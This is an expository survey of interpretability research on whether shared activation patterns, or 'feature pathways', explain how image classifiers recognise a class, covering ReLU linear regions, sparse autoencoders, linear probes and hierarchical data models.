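# Feature pathways in neural classifiers: whether firing patterns explain how a class is recognised

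## What a feature pathway is and what it would have to explain

A feature pathway is a selection of a neural network's internal features, taken from successive layers, that supposedly carries an input to its prediction. Most of the evidence about such pathways comes from image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return a label such as "cat" or "truck" from a fixed list. When a trained classifier processes a picture, some of its features fire and others don't, and the pattern changes from picture to picture. If pictures of cats all made much the same features fire, and those features were things like fur and pointed ears, a list of them could explain how the network recognises a cat. Whether it did would depend on what the list left out and on exactly what is meant by a pathway.

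### From pixels to class scores

A classifier is a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those in the layer below. The basic element of a layer is the unit, or neuron, which multiplies each number it receives by a learned weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. The output is the unit's activation. In many image networks the function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, write it as relu(x) = max(x, 0), so a positive sum goes through unchanged and a negative one becomes zero. ReLU therefore gives a natural distinction between a unit that fires (activation above zero) and one that is silent (exactly zero), and much of the pathway idea depends on this distinction.

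The top layer has one unit per class, which outputs a score for that class. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. During training, an algorithm adjusts all the weights so that the correct class tends to get the highest probability, but nobody specifies what the layers in between should detect.

In a convolutional network, a unit is a small filter, called a channel, that slides over the image, computes the same thing at every position and outputs a map of numbers. To say whether a channel fired for a picture, a researcher has to reduce this map to one number. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), for instance, use the average in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. Researchers who study pathways most often use VGG-16, a network that Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional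 Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. It has 13 convolutional layers of 64 to 512 channels, with three ordinary layers on top. Its filters span only 3 by 3 positions, but two such layers in a row cover 5 by 5 positions and three cover 7 by 7, so higher layers can respond to larger things.

VGG-16 sorts pictures into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection with about 1.3 million labelled training photographs. CIFAR-10 is a much smaller collection of tiny images in ten classes, including cats and trucks.

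*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the vision transformer, or ViT, which cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector of numbers, and adds one extra vector, the class token. The network makes its prediction from the final state of the class token. Each layer has an attention step, in which every patch can take in information from every other, and a small two-layer network that processes each patch separately. Both steps compute a correction and add it to the existing vector, so a ViT passes a running total from layer to layer, whereas VGG-16 passes on only the newest layer's output.

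Shortcuts have a large effect on how similar a ViT's layers are. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, found the lower and upper layers of a ViT far more alike than those of a ResNet, a convolutional network that also has shortcuts. When they trained ViTs without the shortcuts in one block, the layers below that block no longer had much in common with the layers above it. They also found that some of the attention in the lowest layers already reaches across the whole image, which the small filters of a convolutional network cannot do.

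Pathways are harder to define in a ViT than in VGG-16. An ear detector in the tenth layer of VGG-16 can influence the answer only through the units of the layers above it. In a ViT, an early feature can stay in the running total nearly to the end without later units having to pass it on. The ViT also replaces ReLU with a smoother function, GELU, whose output for a negative sum is usually a small negative number rather than zero, so "silent" has to mean "below some threshold" that someone chooses.

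### The expected hierarchy

The expectation that features build on one another is older than deep learning. Klindt and colleagues trace it to the neuroscience of the 1950s, when researchers found cells that fired for dots or for lines of a particular orientation. These findings led to the standard account of the visual system, in which early stages detect simple features, later stages combine them, and single cells at the top represent a hand or a friend's face. That account inspired the design of convolutional networks.

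Zeiler and Fergus produced the best-known pictures of such a hierarchy in an artificial network. For a sample of channels in a network trained on ImageNet, they found the nine images that activated each channel most strongly, then projected each activation back to the pixels to see what had caused it. Layer 2 responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour, layer 3 to textures such as mesh, layer 4 to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects in varying poses. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) went further and reported that one can see a network combine eyes, snout, fur and tongue into a dog's head. They also acknowledged that researchers disagreed about whether features are usually meaningful.

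The nine images that activated one layer-5 channel most strongly seemed to have little in common, but the projection showed that the channel was responding to the grass in their backgrounds. Grass may well help a network tell animals from furniture, even though it is not part of any animal.

In *Understanding the Feedforward Artificial Neural Network Model*, Dai, Tan and Zhan (2017) extended the idea of a hierarchy of features to a route for each class. They reasoned that pictures of one class have similar features and that each unit has learned a feature, so pictures of one class should switch on similar units and follow a similar "class-pathway" to the output. The weak step in this argument is from similar pictures to similar units. Two cats may look alike in ways that the network does not use, and the network may recognise them by different features. Dai and colleagues also computed the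 pathway from the weights, working back from the output unit for a class, rather than by following pictures through the network. This leaves open how closely any actual picture keeps to the pathway.

### Features, firing patterns and three kinds of pathway

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. It may correspond to a single unit or to a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of many units in a layer. Researchers use directions because some units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and because a layer may store more features than it has units by representing them as overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

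The usual tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features drawn from a large learned list. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained on language models, it takes the vector of activations x and computes

z = TopK(E(x − b)),  x̂ = Dz + b

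where E and D are learned tables of weights and b is a learned offset. E gives every feature on the list a score, and TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, the scores (0.2, 3.1, 0.0, 1.7, 0.4) become (0, 3.1, 0, 1.7, 0). D then rebuilds the activations from the survivors, and training shrinks the squared difference between x and the rebuilt x̂. Nothing in this is peculiar to language: *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) has nearly the same formula for the units of any layer, with more features than units. Two cautions apply to any pathway built from such features. The researcher sets k, so the number of features that fire is a decision and not a finding. And the rebuilt activations are only approximate. When Gao and colleagues substituted them into GPT-4, using an autoencoder with 16 million features, the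 model's predictions got worse, to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

A firing pattern is the record, layer by layer, of which units or features are active for one input. For ReLU networks, *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) represents it as a string of ones and zeros, with a one for every unit whose activation is above zero. A pathway is a selection of units or features from successive layers, and a class pathway is one that its proponents claim is common to the inputs of a class. Researchers use the word "pathway" for selections made in quite different ways.

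Some definitions of a pathway include everything that is active. Such a pathway is easy to record, but it includes activity whether or not it helps the classifier recognise the class. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's test pictures, which shows a car with lettering on it, the strongest channel in layer 5 responded to the lettering. Yet when they slid a grey square across the picture, the classifier's output was most sensitive to covering the wheel.

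Others take only the part that matters for the prediction. In *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, Wang, Su and colleagues put an adjustable gate on every channel of VGG-16 and, for one image at a time, closed as many gates as they could while the network's top answer stayed the same. About 13.5% of the channels remained. Khakzar and colleagues instead estimate how much each unit contributes to the output and keep the largest contributors. *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) selects units for a whole class at once. Its path for "bird" keeps the low layers complete and drops unrelated units only higher up, so class pathways share the low layers and differ near the top.

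The most demanding kind of pathway is a graph of causal links between features, which Olah and colleagues call a circuit. Each link has a number showing how strongly one feature raises or lowers the next. A list of features that includes "pointed ear" doesn't show whether the ear feature contributes to the cat score or is only correlated with it. The graph specifies which, and an experimenter can test this by removing the ear feature and seeing whether the cat score changes.

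Other papers use the term more loosely. *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network* (2024) traces pathways from single pixels. Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, sort each layer's activations into a few clusters and describe an image by the sequence of clusters it falls into, for example 2→5→1. A result about one kind of pathway does not necessarily hold for another.

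### Two cats and a truck

Suppose that in some layer one cat picture activates the features {fur, pointed ear, whisker} and another activates {fur, pointed ear, tail}. A picture of a truck activates {wheel, windscreen, cargo bed}. The two cat pictures share two of their three features, and neither shares any with the truck.

The Jaccard overlap divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either set. The cats share two features out of four, so their Jaccard overlap is 2/4 = 0.5. The Dice overlap divides twice the number of shared features by the sum of the two set sizes, here 4/6 = 0.67. For either cat and the truck, both measures are zero. The two measures always rank pairs in the same order, but Dice is higher except at zero and one, so a Dice of 0.67 in one paper and a Jaccard of 0.5 in another represent the same degree of overlap.

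In a real layer, nearly every photograph may activate some of the same features, such as an edge, a corner and a colour contrast. Adding these three to the example raises the Jaccard overlap of the cats to 5/7, or 0.71, and that of cat and truck from zero to 3/9, or 0.33, although the network has become no better at recognising anything. Chance also produces overlap. Dai and colleagues put the typical share of active units in a ReLU network at 25 to 30%. Two pictures that each activated a random 30% of a large layer would have a Dice overlap of about 0.30 and a Jaccard overlap of about 0.18. A high overlap among cats therefore means little without the overlap between cats and trucks in the same layer for comparison.

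### What a pathway would have to explain

A pathway explains how a network recognises a class only if it is consistent and faithful. It is consistent if inputs of the class share it and inputs of other classes do not. It is faithful to the extent that it accounts for what the network computes and predicts. The most direct test of faithfulness is ablation, in which an experimenter removes a unit or feature, by setting it to zero or to a typical value, and sees what changes.

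A person must also be able to understand the explanation. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) defines interpretability as the ability to provide explanations in terms a human understands, ideally as if-then rules. For images, it lists colours, materials, textures, parts, objects and scenes as suitable terms. The rule "if fur and pointed ears, then cat" would therefore qualify, but "if channels 87 and 212, then cat" would not, even if it were accurate.

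A pathway can easily be consistent and readable but wrong as an account of how the network reaches its answer. In the cat example, the network might compute its cat score as fur plus pointed ear, with a weight of zero on the whisker feature. The whisker feature would still fire for a great many cats and no trucks, and anyone could understand it. But ablating it would not change the cat score, so a pathway that included it would be inaccurate.

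A faithful pathway must preserve the network's output and also describe how the original network produced it, but a pathway can do the first without the second. Suppose a unit receives +1 from one neighbour and −2 from another. The sum is −1, so ReLU keeps the unit silent. Pruning the second neighbour raises the sum to +1, so the unit fires and can now help preserve the original prediction. Khakzar and colleagues designed a pruning procedure to exploit this effect in VGG-16. It searches for small sub-networks that preserve the network's response. When it kept a tenth of the units, about 69% of those it kept had been silent in the intact network.

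Kroeger and Bindschaedler test faithfulness in a weaker sense. They train a second model to predict the network's answer from the cluster path alone, and on a task with five hair colours it was right 90% of the time. This accuracy shows how much the path reveals about the answer, but not whether anything on the path produced it. They describe their paths as correlational and as a complement to causal analysis of circuits.

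They also built a case in which a tidy class pathway misleads. They took the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10 and, with 90% probability, pasted a red patch on each cat and a blue patch on each dog. The network they trained on these pictures reached 96.5% accuracy on similar ones but fell to 54%, close to guessing, when they randomised the colours, because it had learned the patches. Of the 4,572 images on one of its paths, 4,531 were cats, which makes it a nearly perfect cat pathway by that measure. But 4,567 of the 4,572 images had a red patch. The path did reflect what the network relied on, but someone who saw only the class labels would have mistaken a detector of red patches for a detector of cats.

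## Theory: what a firing pattern does and does not determine

The tidy path for cats was misleading because of the pictures its network was trained on. Firing patterns also have limits that come from the arithmetic of ReLU units, so no choice of pictures can remove them. The same arithmetic gives a firing pattern a precise meaning.

### One affine function per pattern

In a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units, the score for a class is

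f(x) = a₁ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘReLU(wₘ·x + bₘ) + c

where x is the input, wᵢ and bᵢ are the weights and the constant of unit i, and aᵢ is the weight of its output in the score. Now take only the inputs with one particular firing pattern, and let S be the set of units that are on. Units outside S add nothing. For units in S, ReLU passes the sum through unchanged, so it drops out of the formula:

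f(x) = (Σ aᵢwᵢ)·x + (Σ aᵢbᵢ + c), with both sums over S

This is an affine function, meaning a fixed weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. Each unit switches on at a flat boundary, where wᵢ·x + bᵢ = 0, and a firing pattern specifies one side of every boundary. The inputs that lie on the specified side of every boundary form a region. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove that this region is convex for networks of any depth, so the straight line between any two inputs in a region stays inside it. In a deep network the derivation repeats layer by layer. Inside one region of the first layer, the second layer receives affine functions of the input, so its boundaries are flat there and bend only where they cross a first-layer boundary.

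With one hidden layer, m units and n input values, the number of regions is typically C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,n), where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of m. For 100 units and two inputs this gives 5,051 regions, a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable patterns. Hanin and Rolnick also trained deeper networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits of 784 pixels each, and counted the regions that crossed two-dimensional planes in the input space. The count stayed near half the square of the number of units throughout training. This count is small, but a plane has only two dimensions and the full input space has 784. For a single hidden layer with no more units than pixels, the formula gives 2ᵐ regions, so every pattern is possible.

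Two regions can have the same affine function. If a whole layer is silent, for example, the output is the same constant whatever the earlier units do. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) lists several definitions of a "linear region". They differ in whether such regions count as one, so counts from different papers may not be comparable.

The formula can also be split into individual paths. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, define a path as one input value, one unit in each hidden layer and the output. A path is active if all its units are on, and the network's output is exactly the sum, over active paths, of the input value times the weights along the path. This is the most literal meaning of "pathway" in this literature, but a network with 784 pixels and three hidden layers of 100 units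 has 784 million paths, too many for anyone to read. The share of active paths that two pictures have in common also shrinks with depth. If each picture switches on 30 units in each of three hidden layers, and 20 of those are the same, the pictures share two thirds of their active units but only (2/3)³, or about 30%, of their active paths.

### A counterexample with two units

In general, an activation pattern does not uniquely identify an input or a class of inputs, although *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) describes it as a unique signature of one or the other. Suppose a network has two inputs and two units, h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂), and answers "class A" if the score h₁ − h₂ is positive and "class B" otherwise.

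| Input | h₁, h₂ | Pattern | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2, 1 | on, on | 1 | A |
| (1, 2) | 1, 2 | on, on | −1 | B |
| (2, −1) | 2, 0 | on, off | 2 | A |

The first two inputs have the same on/off pattern but different classes, so a pattern does not have to determine the class. Inputs of the same class can also have different patterns, as the first and third do.

When both units are on, the firing pattern does not determine the class. The score in that region is x₁ − x₂, which changes sign along the diagonal x₁ = x₂, so the border between the classes runs through the middle of the region. In the other three regions, the pattern does determine the class. It is always A when only h₁ is on, and always B when only h₂ is on or neither is. The class also depends on the weights above the units. If the score were h₁ + h₂, the point (1, 2) would have the same firing pattern but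 would be in class A instead of B.

The pattern here omits the strength of activation, which is 2 and 1 for one input and 1 and 2 for the other. A third unit, h₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), can put that information back into the pattern, even with a weight of zero in the score. It is on for (2, 1) and off for (1, 2), and the class is now A exactly when h₁ and h₃ are both on. The pattern now determines the class, but only because it includes a unit that, like the whisker feature in the cat example, has no effect on the answer.

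### What the strengths add in larger networks

A wide network has thousands of boundaries, and its patterns can record strengths quite finely, much as h₃ does. In *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, He, Lei and colleagues (2021) found that in well-trained networks almost every region that held a training picture held only one. Two pictures of the same digit therefore almost never share a complete pattern, but their patterns are close. When they gave each MNIST digit the most common label among the nearest stored patterns, they were right 98.6% to 99.5% of the time for five convolutional networks. With very narrow layers, the same method was right on only about a quarter of the digits.

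Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Sign Code*, extended this to ViTs and to smoother activation functions, for which "on" means a positive output. Their nearest-neighbour classifier used only the signs in the last hidden layer, and it came within three percentage points of the full network's accuracy when the network was deep and wide enough. The gap was substantial in shallow or narrow networks, as expected from the two-unit example.

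They then flipped a random 20% of the signs in every layer while keeping the strengths, which reduced accuracy to about chance. When they instead kept the signs and replaced every strength with a random number, a ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 93–95%. The same replacement lowered the accuracy of a plain ReLU network without shortcuts by about 36 percentage points, so the strengths clearly mattered in that network.

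The comparison somewhat favours the signs. After each replacement of strengths, Göring and colleagues restored the original signs at every later layer, but they let the errors from flipped signs carry through the network. They did this to isolate the two kinds of information, but it meant the network never had to compute the right pattern from the wrong strengths. A flip is also a drastic change for a ReLU unit, since it turns an output of 5 into −5, which no ReLU unit can produce.

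An experiment by Lakshminarayanan and Singh avoids both problems. They took the on/off states from one trained network and imposed them on a second, which had to learn its weights from scratch. The second network did as well on new pictures as an ordinary ReLU network. States from early in training gave worse results. The patterns evidently held most of what training had achieved, although the second network still needed weights to turn them into answers.

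Göring and colleagues trained networks with an added penalty for similar patterns among inputs of the same class. Accuracy stayed high on the training pictures but fell sharply on new ones. So a network can classify its training pictures without any similarity between patterns within a class, but it apparently needs some to classify new pictures. This similarity is a statistical closeness of whole patterns, which is much weaker than a common route through the network.

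### Firing patterns as algebra

Some mathematicians study sets of firing patterns in their own right. They call each pattern, written as a string of ones and zeros, a codeword, and a set of codewords a neural code. In *Hyperplane Neural Codes and the Polar Complex*, Itskov, Kunin and Rosen (2018) studied which codes a single layer can produce when each unit divides the input space with one flat boundary. They also looked for properties that show such a layer cannot produce a given code.

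Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (2026), in *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*, apply this algebra to classifiers. For a given class, they call a string allowed if some input of the class produces it as a codeword, and forbidden otherwise. For each forbidden string they write a product that equals 1 at that string and 0 at every other. If uᵢ is 1 when unit i is on and 0 when it is off, the product for the string 10 is u₁(1 − u₂). The ideal of the class consists of every polynomial one can get by multiplying these products by polynomials and adding the results, in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Every polynomial in the ideal is zero at every allowed codeword, so a short list of polynomials that generates the ideal amounts to a list of rules for the class.

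Their worked example is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The units are the two inputs u₁ and u₂, a unit u₃ that computes "or", and a unit u₄ that computes "and". Class 1 produces only the codewords 1010 and 0110, which leaves 14 forbidden strings. The ideal reduces to four generators: u₄, 1 − u₃, u₁u₂ and 1 − u₁ − u₂. Setting each to zero gives the readable and correct rules that the "and" unit is off, the "or" unit is on, and exactly one input is on.

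The central theorem states that a network assigns an input to a class if and only if the input's codeword makes every generator zero. The two-unit network is a counterexample. Its class A allows the codewords 11 and 10, so the ideal has the single generator 1 − u₁, which is zero exactly when h₁ is on. The input (1, 2) turns h₁ on, but the network assigns it to class B. The proof goes from "the network assigned the input to another class" to "the codeword is forbidden", which is valid only if no two classes share a codeword. Adding the output unit to the codeword would repair the example, but the codeword would then contain the classification itself.

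A second theorem guarantees that the ideal stops changing once the sample of inputs is large enough. This follows from there being finitely many codewords, but the theorem doesn't give the sample size needed. The network that Yerrapati and colleagues trained on MNIST has hidden layers of 64 and 16 units, so there are 2⁸⁰ possible strings but only 60,000 training digits. If nearly every picture has its own pattern, as He and colleagues found in larger networks, most new pictures of a 3 will have a codeword that is absent from the sample and therefore counted as forbidden.

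The results on digits are qualitative. Yerrapati and colleagues report that pictures of the same digit tend to have similar codewords, but they don't measure how similar, and they give no generators for any digit. To interpret a unit, they compare the average of the pictures that switch it on with the average of those that don't. They then use the output weights to describe each digit. For example, a 3 depends strongly on one unit and is opposed by another, and no single unit determines the result. This description comes from the weights and the averages, so the ideal does not yet explain how any digit is recognised.

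### When the data really are hierarchical

Unlike the theory so far, *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) considers inputs built from parts, using an invented task whose hierarchy is known exactly. In its Random Hierarchy Model, each of n_c classes can expand into any of m groups of s high-level features. Each of those features can expand into any of m groups of s lower-level features, and so on for L levels, which gives an input of s^L features. The m groups for one feature are synonyms, so exchanging one for another never changes the class. The expansion rules are random, except that no two features can share a group.

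With eight classes, eight synonyms, three levels and groups of two, an input has eight features, and there are 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Deep networks learned such tasks from about n_c·m^L examples, or 8 × 8³ = 4,096 here. This formula is a scaling law for large m, so 4,096 is only a rough estimate of the number needed. Networks with a single hidden layer needed a fixed fraction of all possible inputs, a number that grows exponentially with the size of the input.

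The formula follows from a counting argument. Because the rules are random, a low-level pair occurs slightly more often in some classes than in others. Synonyms have the same class frequencies, so a learner can find them by counting if the differences between classes exceed the sampling noise. If v is the number of features at each level, the relative size of the differences is about (m^L/mv)^(−1/2). With P training examples, the noise is about (P/(n_c·mv))^(−1/2). The two are equal when P = n_c·m^L. When Cagnetta and colleagues built tasks without these differences, deep networks did little better than guessing even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs.

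To test whether the networks had learned the hierarchy, they replaced groups with synonyms and measured how much each layer's activations changed, relative to how much they differed between two random inputs. After enough training, swapping the lowest-level synonyms hardly changed the activations in the second layer and above. Invariance to level-l synonyms appeared from layer l + 1 onwards.

This is good evidence that a deep network can build up a hierarchy when the data contain one, but it gives only limited support to the class pathway. Two random inputs of the same class start from the same high-level pair only one time in eight, and they may have little in common at lower levels. They are certain to share only the class itself, at the top, after the network has discarded their differences. Even when a task is perfectly hierarchical and the network has learned it perfectly, the members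 of a class may have no common set of parts. The measurements also concern whole layers, so they do not show which units carry a feature.

### Concepts with their own neurons

Lynch (2025), in *Multi-Neuron Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Spiking Neural Networks*, defines what it would mean for a network to recognise a hierarchy of concepts. The networks are models of the brain whose neurons either fire or don't. Every concept above the lowest level has k child concepts, and every concept has its own set of m representing neurons. A lowest-level concept is supported if it is present in the input. For a given fraction r, a higher-level concept is supported if at least that fraction of its children are supported.

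Recognition uses two thresholds, r₁ and r₂, with r₁ ≤ r₂. If a concept is supported at r₂, nearly all its representing neurons must fire with high probability. If it is not supported at r₁, none of them is allowed to fire. Lynch proves that suitably connected networks meet this definition even when some neurons fail at random, and that having more representing neurons makes success more likely.

The definition depends on how the visible parts are distributed as well as how many there are. Suppose each concept has four children, there are two levels below the top concept, and r₂ is 0.75. Nine of the 16 lowest concepts are enough if three children have three parts each, but twelve are too few if two children have all four parts and the other two have only two each.

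In such a network the class pathway exists by construction, because every adequate example of a concept activates nearly the same neurons, and those neurons cause the next level to fire. The proofs show that a network could recognise things in this way, but not whether a trained image classifier does. The definition does state clearly what to look for. Each concept has one fixed set of children, so the model has no counterpart to synonyms. Two concepts at the same level also can't share a child, so a wheel could not belong to both a car and a truck. Lynch calls the uniform structure a drastic simplification. In Jaffard, Vaiter and Reynaud-Bouret's *CHANI* (2024), another model of spiking neurons, a network provably learns classes defined by combinations of features, and one intermediate neuron may serve several classes.

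### How far the models are from photographs

Later work has relaxed several assumptions of the Random Hierarchy Model. Tomasini and Wyart (2024), in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, spread the informative features thinly over the input, so that shifting them slightly leaves the class unchanged, as in pictures. Networks learned to ignore these shifts at the same point as they learned the hierarchy. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, made some expansions at one level much more common than others. The error then fell gradually with more data instead of dropping at a threshold, because the network could learn common expansions long before rare ones.

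The original model also fixes where every group begins and ends. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, let features expand into either two or three parts, so a network has to work out which parts belong together, and one stretch of input can have several readings. Convolutional networks and transformers still learned the task, and the number of examples they needed grew as predicted. That number rises faster with depth than in the original model, though. If expansions into two and three parts are equally likely, each extra level multiplies it by eight times the number of two-part synonyms, instead of by the number of synonyms alone. All branches must still have the same depth.

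*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves part of the original finding, that a deep convolutional network trained one layer at a time learns the task from roughly m^L examples. The proof requires that groups are unambiguous and that the network's designer knows their size. Inputs and labels alone are generally not enough to recover the intermediate rules exactly. The layers instead learn substitutes that serve the same purpose, so the true features generally can't be read off from them.

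Photographs differ from all these models in other ways. A small dark disc may be an eye, a button or a wheel, and often only the surroundings show which. In the Random Hierarchy Model, once the high-level features are fixed, each expands independently of the others, whereas in a photograph the fur on a cat's ear is a good predictor of the fur on its tail. Every feature of an input in the model also comes from a single class label, so a picture of a cat could not include an unrelated truck in the background. Cagnetta and colleagues applied their formula to CIFAR-10, assuming three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, and estimated that 1,000 to 30,000 training pictures are needed, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But they chose the number of levels and synonyms because the values seemed reasonable, and the true figure could easily fall within a thirtyfold range.

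## Recorded activations: how classes separate by layer and whether their inputs share a route

The Random Hierarchy Model showed that a deep network can learn a hierarchy when its data have one. To see what happens with photographs, researchers run thousands of them through a trained network, record the activations in each layer and look for patterns. These records can show whether inputs of one class have similar activations. But because the researchers don't change anything inside the network, they can't tell from the records which of those activations produce the answer.

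### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on the activations of one layer. The probes that Alain and Bengio (2016) describe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* compute

softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the layer's activations for one picture. Training adjusts the weights W and offsets b to predict the correct class, and leaves the network itself alone. A network's last layer has the same form, so a probe's accuracy shows how well the network could do if it had to answer directly from that layer.

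Alain and Bengio put probes on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. A probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error was 94% after the first of the network's 16 blocks, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. The error rose at only one block, by one percentage point.

Training did not guarantee such a steady improvement, because it only pushes the last layer to make the classes separable by a weighted sum. At higher layers, a weighted sum can extract information about the class more easily, but there is no more of that information than at lower layers. Each layer gets its numbers from those below, so the information can only stay the same or shrink.

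Probe accuracy does not always rise with depth. In *The Confusion is Real* (2026), a study of a vision transformer, probes on the early layers became more accurate early in training and then less accurate. *Listening Forward* (2026) reports that the best layer for probing was near the middle in transformers of three sizes. Those networks process sound and learned to predict the next piece of a recording instead of its class, so their training did not specifically require the top layers to separate classes.

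### Information that is present but unused

A probe's accuracy shows that a layer contains information about the class, but not that the network uses it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls this distinction well established, and one of Alain and Bengio's results is an extreme example. They attached probes to a small network for handwritten digits before training it, when all its weights were random. The probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers, with the largest improvement at the first ReLU. The untrained network itself could only have guessed the digit, since its output weights were random too.

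A probe may also succeed by learning the task itself, especially if it has hidden layers of its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model, to predict each word's part of speech. Their control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so "cat" might count as a verb wherever it appeared. A probe has to memorise these labels word by word. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

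A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points) than on the first (26.0). An equivalent control for pictures might split the ImageNet classes into two random halves and compare a probe for that split with one that separates animals from artefacts.

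Researchers disagree about how to choose a probe. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that some prefer the simplest probe, so that success reflects the layer, while others prefer the most powerful, because a weak probe underestimates what the layer contains. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as evidence that a layer encodes a property. A probe is selective if it scores much higher on the real task than on a control task, where each word is given a random label. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74% on a control task, which would have made it the least selective of those compared, although another test had pointed to the opposite. The probe probably scored that high because each random label depends only on the word, so a probe can learn the labels if the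 layer records which word it has received.

Control tasks address the problem of probes that learn too much, but they don't show whether the network uses what a probe detects. Even a highly selective probe could detect a feature that the network represents but gives a weight of zero, like the whiskers in the cat example.

### How sharply the classes separate

Class separation can also be measured without training a classifier. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) uses the ratio

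D = Tr(Σ_W) / Tr(Σ_B)

where Tr(Σ_W) is the total spread of activations around the average for their own class, and Tr(Σ_B) is the spread of the class averages around the overall average. A small D means tight clusters that are far apart. According to *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (2023), earlier experiments had found that a measure of this kind shrinks by roughly the same factor at each layer, a regularity called the law of data separation. With a factor of 0.7, D would fall from 1 to 0.17 in five layers. Both papers prove results of this kind for deep linear networks, which have no ReLU, so the proofs don't cover ordinary classifiers.

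In *How deep is deep enough?* (2018), digit classes moved apart over tens of layers in networks trained without labels. Handwritten examples of the same digit look alike, so a network that learns the common shapes will partly sort the digits by class.

The classes of ImageNet separate much later and more suddenly. In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020) ran 300 pictures from each of 300 classes through ResNet-152. For each picture, they found the 30 others with the closest activations in each layer and counted how many were of the same class. Chance would give one in 300. The average share was only 10% at layer 142, then jumped to 72% in the last few layers. Other ResNets and VGG networks had the same late rise.

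Broad groups formed earlier than single classes. By layer 34 the pictures formed a single cloud with no separate dense regions. A few very simple images, such as dots on a plain background, were among the nearest neighbours of a large share of the others, and one was a neighbour of 75,663 of the 90,000 pictures. By layer 97 two large dense regions had appeared, roughly one for animals and one for artefacts. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, describes these regions splitting after layer 142, first into groups of related classes and then into single classes.

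This sudden change is compatible with the steady improvement of Alain and Bengio's probes because distances and probes measure different things. A probe can give large weights to the few directions that distinguish cats and give the rest no weight, whereas a distance counts all the units equally. A probe can therefore detect cats from a layer's activations even when the similarity between those activations for different pictures depends mostly on something else, such as brightness or background.

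The distances matter more for a pathway that includes every unit that fires. In the middle of ResNet-152, most of the pictures with activations close to those of a given cat picture don't show cats. Cat pictures could still share a pathway there made of a few selected units, but finding it would require a way to choose those units.

### Features that groups of classes share

Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) looked for such units in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* They built a tool that displays the average response of every unit in a layer to every class. It arranges the classes by their place in WordNet, a database of English words in which birds come under vertebrates, vertebrates under organisms, and so on. To find the units most relevant to a group, such as wheeled vehicles, they computed

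R = Q₁/₄(responses to the group) / Q₃/₄(responses to all other pictures)

Three quarters of the pictures in the group produce a response above Q₁/₄, and three quarters of the other pictures produce a response below Q₃/₄. If R is above 1, at least three quarters of the vehicles activate the unit more strongly than at least three quarters of the other pictures.

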